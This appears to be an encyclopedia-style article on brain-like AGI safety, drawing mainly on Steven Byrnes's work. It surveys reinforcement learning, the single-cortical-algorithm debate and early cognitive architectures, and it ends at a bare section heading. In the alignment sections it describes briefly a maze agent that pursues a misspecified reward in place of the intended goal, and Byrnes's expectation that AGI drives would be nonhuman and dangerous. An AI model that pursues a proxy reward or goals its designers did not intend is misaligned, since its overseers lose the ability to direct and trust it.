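# Brain-like artificial general intelligence and its safety

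## What brain-like AGI means

Brain-like artificial general intelligence (brain-like AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that would learn and make decisions using the same main algorithms as the human brain. AGI has no agreed definition, but here it means a machine that can solve unfamiliar problems and get things done across the whole range of human activity, including science and business, without a person keeping the work on track. Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, but some researchers are trying to. Its safety is in question because its goals would develop from a piece of code that its programmers must write, and nobody yet knows how to write that code well.

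Most of the literature on brain-like AGI safety comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, a foundation in California. He published *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) as a series of fifteen essays and has kept revising it. He last revised the opening chapter, which defines brain-like AGI, in June 2026.

### The definition and its neighbours

Byrnes observes that something in the human brain and its surroundings gives people common sense and the ability to figure things out. In his scenario, researchers write code with similar algorithmic ingredients, and the code does the same kinds of intelligent things for the same underlying reasons. He counts this as brain-like AGI whether the researchers took the ingredients from neuroscience or discovered them independently. He compares it to early aircraft. The Wright brothers studied large soaring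 birds, but they left out the flapping and used propellers, which airships already had. A machine could likewise be loosely brain-like and have many features that no brain has.

Byrnes admits that this leaves the definition without a sharp boundary. When a reader asked him where to draw the line, he said the biggest single test is probably whether the system does actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning (explained in the maze example below). If it does, he thinks there is a good chance that some of his claims apply to it at least partly, though he doesn't guarantee it.

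Brain-like AGI differs from whole brain emulation, in which engineers would scan one person's brain in fine detail and simulate it cell by cell. If that worked, the simulation would have that person's memories and affections. Builders of brain-like AGI would copy only the brain's method of learning. They would supply the machine's drives, and it would acquire its own knowledge. Byrnes thinks this is a much smaller job than understanding a whole brain, just as many programmers can train an image-recognition network but none can explain the millions of numbers inside it once it is trained.

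The term also doesn't refer to hardware. Nerve cells signal to each other in brief electrical pulses called spikes, and some engineers build chips or networks that do the same. A brain-like AGI could run on such a chip or on ordinary processors, and the chip could also run something quite unlike a brain. For safety, Byrnes cares much more about what the system learns to predict and what earns it reward than about the underlying circuitry.

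Some critics find the concept incoherent because they think intelligence needs a body and a society. Byrnes replies in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) that the Irish writer Christopher Nolan became an acclaimed author despite lifelong quadriplegia, and that programmers could give the machine a virtual body, a robot body or simulated hormones. For a society, many AGIs could talk to one another. Byrnes thus answers the claim that embodiment makes the project impossible, but concedes that builders may have to provide a body and a social world.

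### Five parts of the brain

The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, central to perception, language and planning. The striatum lies beneath it, exchanges signals with it in loops, and helps select actions and judge how promising they are. Together they make up about 80 percent of the brain's volume, according to the figures in Byrnes's *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026). The cerebellum, a tightly folded structure at the back of the head, adds about 10 percent. It tunes movement and timing, and at least one man without a cerebellum is able to hold a job.

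The remaining two parts are small. The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, regulates hunger, thirst, body temperature and hormones. In rodents, researchers have also found small groups of cells there that coordinate aggression, parenting and sociability. The brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord and controls breathing and many reflexes. It also does some sensing of its own. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds and connects directly to an escape circuit.

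According to *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a review that draws on recent whole-brain cell atlases, the cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but the greatest variety of neuron types is in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. That is roughly what one would expect if the large regions were general learning machinery and the small ones held many separate built-in instincts. Byrnes believes the brain is organized this way, and that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum all learn from scratch.

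An older hypothesis, which the neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed in 1999, sorts the three large structures by how they learn. It appears in *Chapter 1. Introduction*, a teaching text from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology. On this view, the cerebellum specializes in supervised learning, which compares each attempt with a correct answer. The cortex specializes in unsupervised learning, which finds patterns without answers or rewards. The basal ganglia, which include the striatum, specialize in reinforcement learning, or learning from reward.

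### Learning to find food in a maze

A small agent starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze and walks up to the junction. A left turn leads to a dead end, where the run stops, and a right turn leads into a corridor with food at the far end. The reward function, which is the rule that scores what happens, gives 1 for reaching the food and 0 for everything else. At first the agent turns at random.

The reward comes only at the end, so by itself it is little help at the junction. The agent therefore also learns a value function, an estimate for each place of how much reward will follow from there. After every step it compares what it expected with what it found:

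$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $V(s)$ is the value of the place the agent left, and $V(s')$ is the value of the place it reached. The discount factor $\gamma$, say 0.9, makes later rewards count for less. The agent then adds a fraction of $\delta$, say half, to $V(s)$.

All the values begin at 0. On the first lucky run, the step from the corridor to the food gives a $\delta$ of 1, and the corridor's value rises to 0.5. On the second run, the step from the junction into the corridor gives a $\delta$ of 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, even though that step doesn't reach food, and the junction's value rises to 0.225. On the third run, the foot of the T gains some value too. The values spread backward from the food like this until they can guide the first step.

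An actor-critic agent divides the work. The critic keeps the value function, while the actor proposes moves and adjusts its habits according to $\delta$. After the second run, a right turn at the junction produces a positive $\delta$ and the actor becomes more inclined to repeat it. A left turn produces −0.225, and the actor becomes less inclined to go that way. (In Byrnes's account of the brain, the critic is one of many learned predictors, which he calls thought assessors.)

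This agent has learned habits but has no model of its surroundings. Suppose that, while it watches, someone blocks the corridor on the right and opens a door from the dead end on the left to the food. The agent will keep turning right until repeated failures to find food lower the value it has learned for that turn. An agent that also has a world model can imagine both routes, predict that the left one now leads to food, and turn left on its first attempt. This is planning, and model-based reinforcement learning combines it with learning from reward.

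Byrnes uses the term in a minimal sense. A child qualifies if, after touching a hot stove, they come to think of touching it as bad and use what they know about kitchens to avoid doing it again. Byrnes places MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, in the same broad family. But *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* describes the human brain as running a variation on the method that nobody has yet invented, so the maze agent illustrates the vocabulary and should not be taken as a model of the cortex.

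### Thinking like a person, wanting something else

If we change one line of the maze program so that the dead end scores 1 and the food scores 0, the agent will learn to seek the dead end instead, even though its learning rule and planning stay the same. Likewise, a scaled-up machine could think much as a person does without wanting anything a person wants.

Byrnes's *Two subsystems* (revised 2026) suggests that humans and squirrels have vaguely similar learning machinery, but that humans get reward for high social status and squirrels for burying nuts. Byrnes calls this oversimplified. A programmer can reward an AI for something stranger, such as the growth of a company's bank balance, or for nothing at all. Byrnes remarks that if MuZero's reward function always returned 0, the program would output random moves forever and would not start pursuing justice.

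Byrnes sorts the possible drives into three groups. The first contains the few that a brain-like AGI would probably need to become intelligent, such as curiosity and perhaps an attraction to human speech, at least early in training. The second contains the other human drives, from hunger and awe to the social instincts behind compassion and guilt. The third contains any other drive a programmer might invent. He expects developers to include the first group because the AGI won't work without it, to leave out the second because it is unnecessary and nobody knows how the brain implements it, and to draw freely on the third.

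Byrnes's argument depends heavily on the claim that human social instincts are unnecessary for intelligence, and his main evidence is high-functioning sociopaths. They master language and science, make elaborate plans, and can answer questions about ethics correctly without caring about the answers. This shows that general intelligence survives large changes in social drives, but not that it would develop without any. Sociopaths, as Byrnes says, seem to keep some social drives, and they also grow up in human bodies among other people. Nonhuman drives are also not necessarily dangerous. Byrnes believes that the default drives would be both nonhuman and dangerous, but he treats the danger as a further claim that needs its own argument.

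### How large language models differ

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots and software agents, come by their abilities along another route. Developers first train a network on web pages, books and articles to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. The quantity that this stage maximizes, as *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) defines it, amounts to

$$\sum_{i} \log p_\theta(w_i \mid c_i)$$

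Here $w_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $c_i$ stands for all the tokens before it. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to maximize the probability it gives each actual token, given $c_i$. Developers can then fine-tune the model on thousands to millions of labelled examples so that it follows instructions. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank the model's outputs, a separate reward model learns from the rankings, and the LLM learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly (*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, 2026). Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. In a simple case, a program extracts the final number from the answer to a mathematics problem and awards 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong (*LLMs as High-Dimensional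 Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, 2026); for computer code, the check can be a set of tests. Under RLVR the model usually writes out a line of reasoning before it answers, which *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) counts as another difference from RLHF.

Both of the later stages use reward, so LLMs, like brains, have reward functions. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that competent behaviour in a brain comes entirely from reinforcement learning, whereas in an LLM it comes largely from imitating people. By the time an LLM starts on RLVR, it can already write like a person. A brain-like AGI would have to discover what works, as the maze agent did, even if it had read the same books as the LLM. This contrast weakens as RLVR makes up more of an LLM's training, because more of the LLM's skill then comes from rewards rather than text. Byrnes does not count today's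 LLMs as AGI.

### Alignment, and whether anyone should want this

*The technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, revised 2026) defines technical alignment as the problem of building an AGI that has the motivations its designers intended. Byrnes deliberately leaves open what those motivations should be. Other writers specify them, defining an aligned AI as one that tries to do what its supervisor currently wants, one that shares its supervisor's values, or one that shares the values of humanity as a whole. Under Byrnes's definition, an AGI that wanted only to design a better solar cell would be aligned if its designers intended that. A murderous AGI would also be aligned if its designers intended it to be murderous, so an aligned AGI is not necessarily a good one.

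Suppose the designer wants an agent that finds food in the maze, but writes a reward of 1 for reaching the end of the right-hand corridor, where the food is. While the food stays there, nobody can tell from the agent's behaviour that the reward differs from what the designer wanted. If the designer moves the food, the agent still goes to the end of the corridor.

Some people who write about brain-like AGI think it is worth building, but not all of them want it to exist. Jeff Hawkins, who co-founded the company Numenta to work out how the neocortex operates, wants to build it. In his book *A Thousand Brains*, he argues that the work carries no risk of a catastrophic accident because a neocortex on its own has no more goals than a map does. Byrnes credits Hawkins's writings with pushing him toward his own picture of the brain, and he accepts much of the premise. But he objects in *Two subsystems*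 that nobody plans to build only a neocortex. A useful AGI will also have a part that supplies drives, and Hawkins says little about how to design it.

Byrnes treats brain-like AGI as a threat model, meaning a danger described in detail so that people can prepare for it. He compares himself to earthquake-safety engineers, whom no one assumes to be fond of earthquakes, rather than to people who work on rocket safety, who he says tend to love rockets. He expects brain-like AGI will probably kill everyone, and he hopes nobody invents it before somebody has a good plan for making it safe.

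## The dispute over a single cortical algorithm, 1957 to today

How hard it would be to invent a brain-like AGI depends partly on how many algorithms the cortex runs. Researchers have one thing to work out if vision, language and planning all come from one learning algorithm that receives different inputs, but they may have hundreds if evolution built a separate mechanism for each. The idea of a single algorithm grew out of recordings that Vernon Mountcastle, a physiologist at Johns Hopkins University, made in the brains of cats in the 1950s.

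### Mountcastle's columns

Mountcastle lowered a fine electrode into the part of the neocortex that receives signals from the skin and joints, and recorded what each cell responded to. When the electrode went straight down, nearly all the cells in its path responded to the same kind of stimulation, such as a bent hair or a rotated joint, at about the same place on the body. When it went in at 45 degrees, the place shifted gradually. In 1957 he concluded that the cells form vertical columns at most half a millimetre wide. *The life of the cortical column* (Haueis, 2016) reports that his colleagues were so sceptical that some of his co-workers asked him to leave their names off the paper. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel later found columns in the visual cortex too, where the cells in a column respond most strongly to edges at the same angle.

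The neocortex is a sheet about 2 millimetres thick, and most of it has six layers. In sensory areas, fibres from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, bring signals into layer 4. Cells there amplify the signals by exciting one another, while inhibition from neighbouring cells limits the activity. Upper layers mostly send signals to other parts of the cortex, and lower layers send many of theirs to structures beneath it. A column runs through all six layers. *Columnar connectome* defends the column as the basic unit of the cortex and gives a count of tens of thousands of neurons in each one. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) describes the human cortex as about 100 million repetitions of a smaller unit. Byrnes adds that dozens of theories try to explain what each layer does, and that they all disagree.

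In 1978 Mountcastle proposed that these local circuits do much the same kind of processing in every region of the neocortex. He wrote that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex, nor sensory about the sensory ...". On this view, an area is visual because of where its signals come from and where they go. Jeff Hawkins, who later built machines based on the idea, took Mountcastle to mean that every region runs a common algorithm. Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* objects that Mountcastle wrote only of a similar processing function. This is a weaker claim because two circuits could filter their input in the same way and still learn by different rules.

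Later research has cast doubt on the column itself. In a review for the column's fiftieth anniversary, the vision researchers Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams reported "the disappointing realization that the column may have no function". Stained tissue shows no borders where the cells' responses change. Mountcastle later suggested that narrower "minicolumns" hold together because their vertical connections are stronger than their horizontal ones. But *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* gives an example from the visual cortex of cats in which 90 percent of synapses reach neurons more than 100 micrometres away. Columnar patterns also vary between species. Many mammals have stripes of visual cortex that favour one eye or the other, but tree shrews have none, and in squirrel monkeys the pattern varies even within one animal (*Strategies for assembling columns and layers in the Drosophila visual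 system*).

All this counts against the column as a building block, but much less against the 1978 proposal. A cortex without real columns could still run the same algorithm everywhere, just as a blur filter applies the same operation to every part of a photograph without cutting it into tiles.

### Sending sight to the auditory cortex

If a cortical area's input determines what it does, then auditory cortex that receives signals from the eyes should start to behave like visual cortex. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested this in newborn ferrets. They cut off the normal input to the auditory part of the thalamus, and nerve fibres from the eyes grew into it instead. The thalamus then passed the visual signals along its usual route to the auditory cortex.

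Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, compared the auditory cortex of four such ferrets with the visual cortex of three normal ones. Cells in the rewired cortex responded most strongly to edges at particular angles, and were as selective as cells in normal visual cortex. Cells that responded most to the same angle clustered together, as in visual cortex, and the clusters met at points called pinwheels. But the map of these angles was cruder, with 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre against 4.5 in normal visual cortex. Long-range connections in the rewired cortex were patchier than in normal auditory cortex but less regular than in visual cortex.

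The group also trained rewired ferrets to respond in one way to lights and in another to sounds. Even when only the rewired pathway could carry the signal, the animals responded to light in the way they had learned for light. They could also tell coarse gratings from fine ones, though less sharply than with normal vision. After the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets could barely detect the light.

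In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) deny that any area of cortex can take on a new kind of computation, even early in life. They argue that auditory and visual cortex already have much the same basic circuit, so the auditory cortex needed no new abilities to detect a light. Sur's group had similarly suggested that the primary sensory areas, where signals from each sense first reach the cortex, all perform certain standard operations on whatever comes in. This criticism of rewiring therefore supports Mountcastle, but only for primary sensory areas. As Makin and Krakauer point out, nobody knows what would have happened if the visual signals had gone to the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that is important for planning.

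### Braille in the visual cortex

People blind from early in life use their visual cortex when they read Braille with their fingers. Brain scans in the 1990s showed the activity, but a region can be active without contributing to the reading. Researchers therefore used transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), which sends a magnetic pulse through the skull to briefly disrupt the area beneath it. Pulses over the visual cortex doubled the errors of blind Braille readers but had no effect on sighted volunteers reading raised Roman letters by touch (*Transcranial brain stimulation*). *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* describes an expert blind reader who lost all ability to read Braille after a stroke damaged the visual cortex on both sides of her brain.

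So the visual cortex contributes something to these readers' Braille reading, but its role is less clear. Makin and Krakauer find it suspicious that the pulses disrupted reading more over the visual cortex than over the touch area for the reading hand. Pulses also spread to other regions, and in blind people they disrupt the processing of word meanings, so they may interfere with language rather than touch. Sighted people who learn Braille use a "visual" word area when they read it by finger. Another area responds to bodies, whether sighted people see them or blind people feel them. Makin and Krakauer conclude that an area keeps its function when it loses input from its usual sense, and performs it using whatever signals remain.

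This explanation is harder to apply to grammar and arithmetic. In *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review studies in which the visual cortex of people born blind responds more strongly to sentences with complicated syntax and to harder mathematics problems. They accept Makin and Krakauer's strict test for a new function and don't say that it has been met, but they doubt that strengthening existing inputs is enough to explain such selective responses.

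Some of the necessary connections may be there from birth. In *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks*, Tian, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared brain scans of 475 infants about two weeks old, from the Developing Human Connectome Project, with scans of 30 blind and 50 sighted adults. They measured which regions' activity rises and falls together at rest. In sighted adults, activity in the visual areas outside the primary visual cortex mainly tracks activity in the areas for hearing, touch and movement. In blind adults, as in the infants, it mainly tracks activity in the prefrontal cortex. The infants' overall pattern of connections correlated at 0.72 with that of the blind adults and 0.52 with that of the sighted adults. The connections of the infants' primary visual cortex were intermediate between those of the two adult groups.

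It seems that a newborn's visual areas already have a link with the prefrontal cortex, and that sight weakens it relative to the other links. But two areas whose activity rises and falls together aren't necessarily directly connected. Tian and Xiao also co-wrote both papers, so the papers are not independent.

### Monkeys that never saw a face

Adult monkeys and humans have patches of visual cortex that respond more to faces than to other things, always in roughly the same places. These patches look like excellent examples to people who believe in built-in modules. In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) raised three macaques without letting them see a face. Their keepers played with them several times a day but wore welders' masks, and a curtain hid the other monkeys, though the three could still hear and smell them. The researchers then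 scanned the macaques' brains while showing them pictures.

Normally raised monkeys had four or five clear face patches by about 200 days old. The deprived monkeys had weak and inconsistent ones, or none, but they had patches for hands, bodies and scenes in the usual places, and their map of visual space was normal. They looked mostly at hands, whereas other monkeys look mostly at faces. Even after they later lived among other monkeys and saw faces all the time, their face patches never became as strong as normal ones.

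Face patches need experience to develop, but experience alone doesn't explain why they appear in the same place in every normal animal. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (Arcaro and Livingstone, 2024) offers an explanation that requires no built-in picture of a face. Newborn monkeys already have maps of the visual field throughout their visual cortex. The parts of the map that cover the centre of vision respond best to small, curved shapes, and the outer parts respond best to large, straight ones. Young monkeys look straight at faces, so faces keep stimulating the same central patch until it specializes in them. The same process can produce patches for things the brain didn't evolve to recognize. For example, children who played a great deal of Pokémon developed an area that prefers Pokémon characters.

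Two other findings complicate this. Japanese macaques that spent their first months without seeing faces still preferred to look at them (*Face processing in animal models*), so some primates may have a crude face detector from birth. This detector could be outside the cortex and help train it. People blind from birth also have a brain area that responds selectively when they feel 3D-printed faces (*Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity*). They had presumably touched faces before, at least their own, so the area may still need experience to develop, even though it doesn't need sight. The finding still challenges an explanation that relies on where an animal looks, and it suggests that an area's connections to the rest of the brain help determine what it will do.

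### What fits in the genome

Another argument for learning needs no animals. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record:

$$3 \times 10^9 \times 2 \text{ bits} = 6 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} = 0.75 \text{ gigabytes}$$

A human brain has roughly $10^{14}$ synapses, the connections between neurons. If the genome had to store just one bit for each, such as whether it is strong or weak, that would take 12.5 terabytes. This is about 17,000 times as much as the genome can hold, and the genome also has to encode the rest of the body. Recording which of the brain's 86 billion or so neurons each synapse leads to would take about 36 more bits per synapse, bringing the total to about 600,000 times the genome's capacity.

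Byrnes applies the argument to the cerebellum, which has about 50 billion tiny neurons called granule cells. Each mixes a few incoming signals and passes on the result. The whole genome comes to an eighth of a bit per granule cell, so he thinks the cells must connect to nearby inputs largely at random. (Genetically identical fruit flies do have different wiring in the corresponding part of the brain.) If the wiring is largely random, the genome can't specify in advance what each granule cell's signal means, so the cells downstream have to learn it.

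One reply is that a short program can produce a long output. Arcaro and Livingstone describe such a program in the visual system, where each area passes a mirror image of its map to the next area, so a single rule lays out a whole series of maps. Similarly, a table of how likely each of 1,000 types of neuron is to connect to each type would have a million entries. At one byte per entry, it would take up one megabyte, little more than a thousandth of the genome.

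So the genome is too small to list every synapse, but it has plenty of room for wiring rules and for strong priors, meaning built-in leanings that make some things much easier to learn than others. Its size doesn't show whether the cortex has one learning algorithm or fifty, because the genome could easily hold fifty.

### The case for built-in structure

The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, and the psychologist Steven Pinker, reject the idea that the cortex is one general-purpose learner. In their view, the mind is a set of special-purpose tools that natural selection shaped for problems our ancestors faced repeatedly. Language is the most common example.

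Strokes around the time of birth provide some evidence that regions of young cortex are not interchangeable. If any region could do any job, others should be able to take over the work of a damaged one. But Makin and Krakauer report that most children who have these strokes are left with lifelong disabilities. Language sometimes recovers well after damage on the left side of the brain, but it then relies on the matching regions on the right, which also take some part in language in healthy people. These findings don't show that young cortex contains a ready-made language tool, because regions with the same learning rule can still differ in their connections.

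Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, made a related case in *A critique of pure learning* (2019), arguing that most animal behaviour owes more to wiring that evolved than to clever learning within one lifetime. He also cited the small size of the genome, but concluded instead that the genome must hold compressed rules for making good connections because it can't list every one. Byrnes objects in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* that Zador treats the brain as a single thing and never considers that the cortex might be very different from the brainstem. The objection is fair, because the wiring that lets an animal walk within hours of birth need not be in the cortex.

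Others speak of "evolutionary pretraining", comparing the newborn cortex to a neural network that evolution has already trained once. The macaque experiment is evidence against this view if they mean that the cortex has useful content at birth, such as a patch that recognizes faces. If they mean only that it starts with a helpful layout and biases, their disagreement with Byrnes is mostly about wording.

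### Learning from scratch

Byrnes's own hypothesis is about when the brain's abilities appear, not how many algorithms it has. He proposes that signals from the cortex, striatum and cerebellum are at first no more useful to the animal than random ones, and that these regions learn everything useful they do during its lifetime. His definitions of the three regions include the hippocampus and part of the amygdala. The hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, are useful from birth.

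He thinks the genome provides the cortex's learning rules, its large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each part learns, so the cortex is not a blank slate. The cortex can also learn things that don't come from the outside world. He imagines a bird whose brainstem can already tell a good song from a bad one but contains no instructions for singing. The bird experiments until its song sounds right, and ends up with a song that we would rightly call innate.

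Learning from scratch is also a narrower idea than plasticity, which covers any lasting change in the brain. Mice have a circuit in the hypothalamus that makes them more aggressive the more fights they win. Byrnes regards this as a tally, with perhaps one adjustable number inside an otherwise fixed program. A learning algorithm may have millions of such numbers and would probably do better with more, whereas scaling up a tally makes no sense.

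Byrnes's hypothesis that the cortex learns from scratch doesn't depend on uniformity. He says it could still be true if 50,000 parts of the cortex used 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms. Evidence of differences between regions can therefore weaken Mountcastle's proposal without weakening Byrnes's. Byrnes does believe that the cortex is roughly uniform, and he thinks anyone who agrees should also accept learning from scratch. If the same algorithm handles both sight and speech, the simplest explanation is that it learned them from different data, much as networks of one design can learn to produce text, images or music.

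Newborns are the natural place to test Byrnes's hypothesis. He cites a 2023 paper by the developmental scientists Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who conclude that the cortex has no control over eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond. But such tests are difficult to interpret. By three months a baby has had about 4 million waking seconds in which to learn, and learning may have started in the womb. Even before birth, waves of spontaneous activity in the retina refine the visual maps, so there is no clear point at which construction ends and learning begins. Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from years of explaining facts about the brain under this assumption without getting stuck. That is only modest evidence, since he also judges whether the explanations are good.

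It is hard to say how many neuroscientists agree with Byrnes. Randall O'Reilly, who builds computer models of the brain, explicitly accepts that the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes expects that Hawkins and Dileep George, who also works on brain-inspired AI, would accept most of the hypothesis. He considers *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology* (2017), by George Ellis and Mark Solms, the closest match in print. He counts Cosmides, Tooby and Pinker as opponents, along with Joshua Tenenbaum, who models thought as a kind of probabilistic program. He suspects that most neuroscientists have never asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch.

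### Which kind of uniformity survives

The idea that every patch of cortex is identical is no longer defensible. Regions differ in the thickness of their layers and the shapes of their cells, and one widely used map divides the cortex into 180 areas. Before birth, the activity of genes such as *Emx2* and *Pax6* varies gradually across the cortex and helps determine where the visual, auditory and motor areas form. In the infants Tian and colleagues studied, different areas were already connected to different parts of the brain two weeks after birth.

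A looser version of the claim has better support. Whole-brain cell atlases are consistent with it, since they show the greatest variety of neuron types in deep structures rather than in the cortex. This suggests that the cortex repeats a fairly standard set of parts, though it doesn't show what algorithm those parts carry out. Byrnes also points out that the older kinds of cortex, with only three layers, change gradually into the six-layered kind. One algorithm with different settings could work at every step of that transition, which would be hard for a blend of two unrelated algorithms.

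A common cortical circuit with regional settings remains plausible, with each region specializing according to its starting connections and experience. The evidence for this idea is good in the sensory areas but thin in the prefrontal cortex, which matters more for an AGI that has to plan. If the idea holds there too, developers of a brain-like AGI will need to discover one family of learning rules, and Byrnes thinks they could copy many of the regional settings from published neuroscience.

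## Attempts to build general intelligence from the brain, 1980s to 2021

Researchers tried to build a general intelligence without waiting for neuroscientists to agree on what the cortex computes. The first groups copied human thinking as psychologists described it and mostly ignored neurons. Later groups copied more of the brain, in one case down to individual synapses. None had succeeded by 2021.

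### Minds made of rules

A cognitive architecture is a program that provides the fixed parts of a mind, such as its memory systems and its way of choosing actions, to which users add knowledge. Soar is one of the best known. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created its first version in 1982, according to *Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (2019). Soar's long-term memory contains if-then rules, which propose steps that would change the current state of a problem. Soar uses the rules to choose a step, takes it and repeats the process.

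Suppose Soar controls the agent at the junction of the T-shaped maze, and has rules that propose turning left and turning right but none that prefers either. This is an impasse, so Soar creates a subgoal of deciding which way to turn. If it also has rules that predict where each turn leads, it can simulate both, find that the right turn leads to food, and store a new rule for turning right at this junction, which prevents the impasse on the next run. Soar's designers call this way of learning rules chunking, and *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) likens it to a program updating its own source code.

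ACT-R, which John Anderson developed at Carnegie Mellon University, has a similar structure but a different purpose. As Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, explains, Soar's developers mainly wanted capable AI agents, while ACT-R's wanted to model human behaviour. ACT-R therefore has to forget things at about the rate that people do. It gives every stored fact a level of activation:

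$$B = \ln \sum_j t_j^{-d}$$

Here $t_j$ is the number of seconds since the $j$th time the fact came up, and $d$ is usually 0.5. A fact that came up once, 100 seconds ago, has an activation of ln 0.1, or about −2.3. If it also came up 25 seconds ago, the activation is ln (0.1 + 0.2), or about −1.2. Higher activation makes recall faster and more reliable, so the formula lets ACT-R predict how long a person will take to answer a question.

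LIDA, built by Stan Franklin's group at the University of Memphis, implements global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness. In this theory, many unconscious processes compete for attention, and the winner's content becomes available to all the others. LIDA runs this competition several times a second and uses the winning content to choose an action and to learn.

In 2017 Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere, one of ACT-R's developers, argued that the field had converged on a "standard model of the mind". In this model, the mind has a working memory, separate long-term memories for facts and skills, and modules for perception and movement, and it selects one action about every 50 milliseconds. The organisers of USC ICT's *2017 Symposium* on the model warned that it was incomplete, and that it often omitted things because researchers disagreed about them rather than because they were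 unimportant. In *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, Bello and Bringsjord criticised a "glaring omission" from the model and questioned the evidence for convergence. Their second criticism seems reasonable, because the field's leading designers had been studying one another's programs for decades and so had not reached agreement independently.

Researchers used these architectures in robots, military simulations and tutoring programs. They were still building on ACT-R and Soar in November 2026, when *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* combined the two with language models. But people have to write much of what the programs know. Even in ACT-R, which has several ways of learning, the modeller must supply the starting rules and specify what kinds of memories a task allows, and learning then mostly adjusts what the modeller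 supplied.

### Leabra's three learners

Randall O'Reilly started from the cortex's ability to learn. O'Reilly, Hazy and Herd (2015), in *The Leabra Cognitive Architecture*, describe a network of simulated neurons that begins with almost no knowledge and adjusts the strength of its connections. In simplified form, the change in a connection is

$$\Delta w \propto xy - \theta$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the activities of the sending and receiving neurons, and $\theta$ is a threshold that follows their recent joint activity. Suppose a reader expects one word and meets another. Two neurons that represent the expected word might have a joint activity of 0.8 while the expectation builds, and 0.2 once the real word appears. The difference is −0.6, so their connection weakens. The neurons for the real word go the other way and their connection strengthens. A slower component of the threshold stops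 any neuron from taking over. O'Reilly and colleagues derived the rule from a detailed model of a synapse, and it captured roughly 80 percent of the variation in how that model's connections changed.

Leabra uses the same basic mechanisms in every region but with different settings, which is close to the idea of a common cortical circuit. In the back part of the cortex, 15 to 25 percent of neurons are active at once and learning is slow. Memories overlap, so the network learns what they have in common. In the hippocampus, which stores memories of particular events, far fewer neurons are active at once. If a neuron has a 1 percent chance of taking part in a given memory, its chance of taking part in two unrelated ones is 0.01², or 1 in 10,000. Because memories overlap so little, new ones barely disturb old ones, but the hippocampus generalizes poorly. The prefrontal cortex holds information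 by keeping neurons firing, and the basal ganglia control when that information is replaced.

One Leabra model recognized objects from 100 categories and was more than 90 percent accurate on objects it had not seen. The most complete one worked through a series of intelligence-analysis puzzles that take people about an hour, but its builders had to add scaffolding to keep its steps in order and were removing it only gradually. Most published Leabra models simulated one component at a time. O'Reilly and colleagues had a plausible account of what each part of the brain contributes, but had not shown that the parts, once connected, could learn an open-ended range of tasks.

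### Spaun draws its answers

Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo built Spaun, a model that combines many brain regions, and left most of the learning for later work. Its 2.5 million neurons communicate in spikes and are arranged in simplified versions of the visual cortex, prefrontal cortex, basal ganglia and other regions. Spaun sees images of digits and symbols and draws its answers with a simulated arm. *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (Eliasmith et al., 2012) reports tests on eight tasks: copying a digit's handwriting, recognizing digits, learning which of three choices gives the most reward, repeating a list, counting, answering questions about a list, spotting a pattern in strings of symbols, and solving puzzles like those in an IQ test.

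To remember a list, Spaun compresses each digit into a pattern of activity, binds it to its position, and adds the results:

$$M = \text{TWO} \otimes P_1 + \text{SEVEN} \otimes P_2$$

Each term stands for a long list of numbers, which neurons represent by their firing. The operation ⊗ blends two such lists into one of the same length. To recall the second digit, Spaun reverses the blending with $P_2$. The result is roughly SEVEN, plus noise from the other digits in the sequence. Longer sequences add more noise, and like people, Spaun remembers the first and last items best.

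Spaun recognized 94 percent of unfamiliar handwritten digits, compared with about 98 percent for people. On the reasoning puzzles, it scored 88 percent after an adjustment to make the tests comparable, and people scored 89 percent. It also switched between tasks without changes to the program.

Spaun could not learn a completely new task. The researchers had calculated nearly all its connection strengths with an optimization method, and these changed during use only in the three-choice task. O'Reilly and colleagues called this method a purely engineering process, unlike learning in a human brain. Spaun had few concepts beyond the digits 0 to 9, and it could not move its eyes. According to SciTechDaily, simulating one second of its activity took hours.

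### Simulating the tissue

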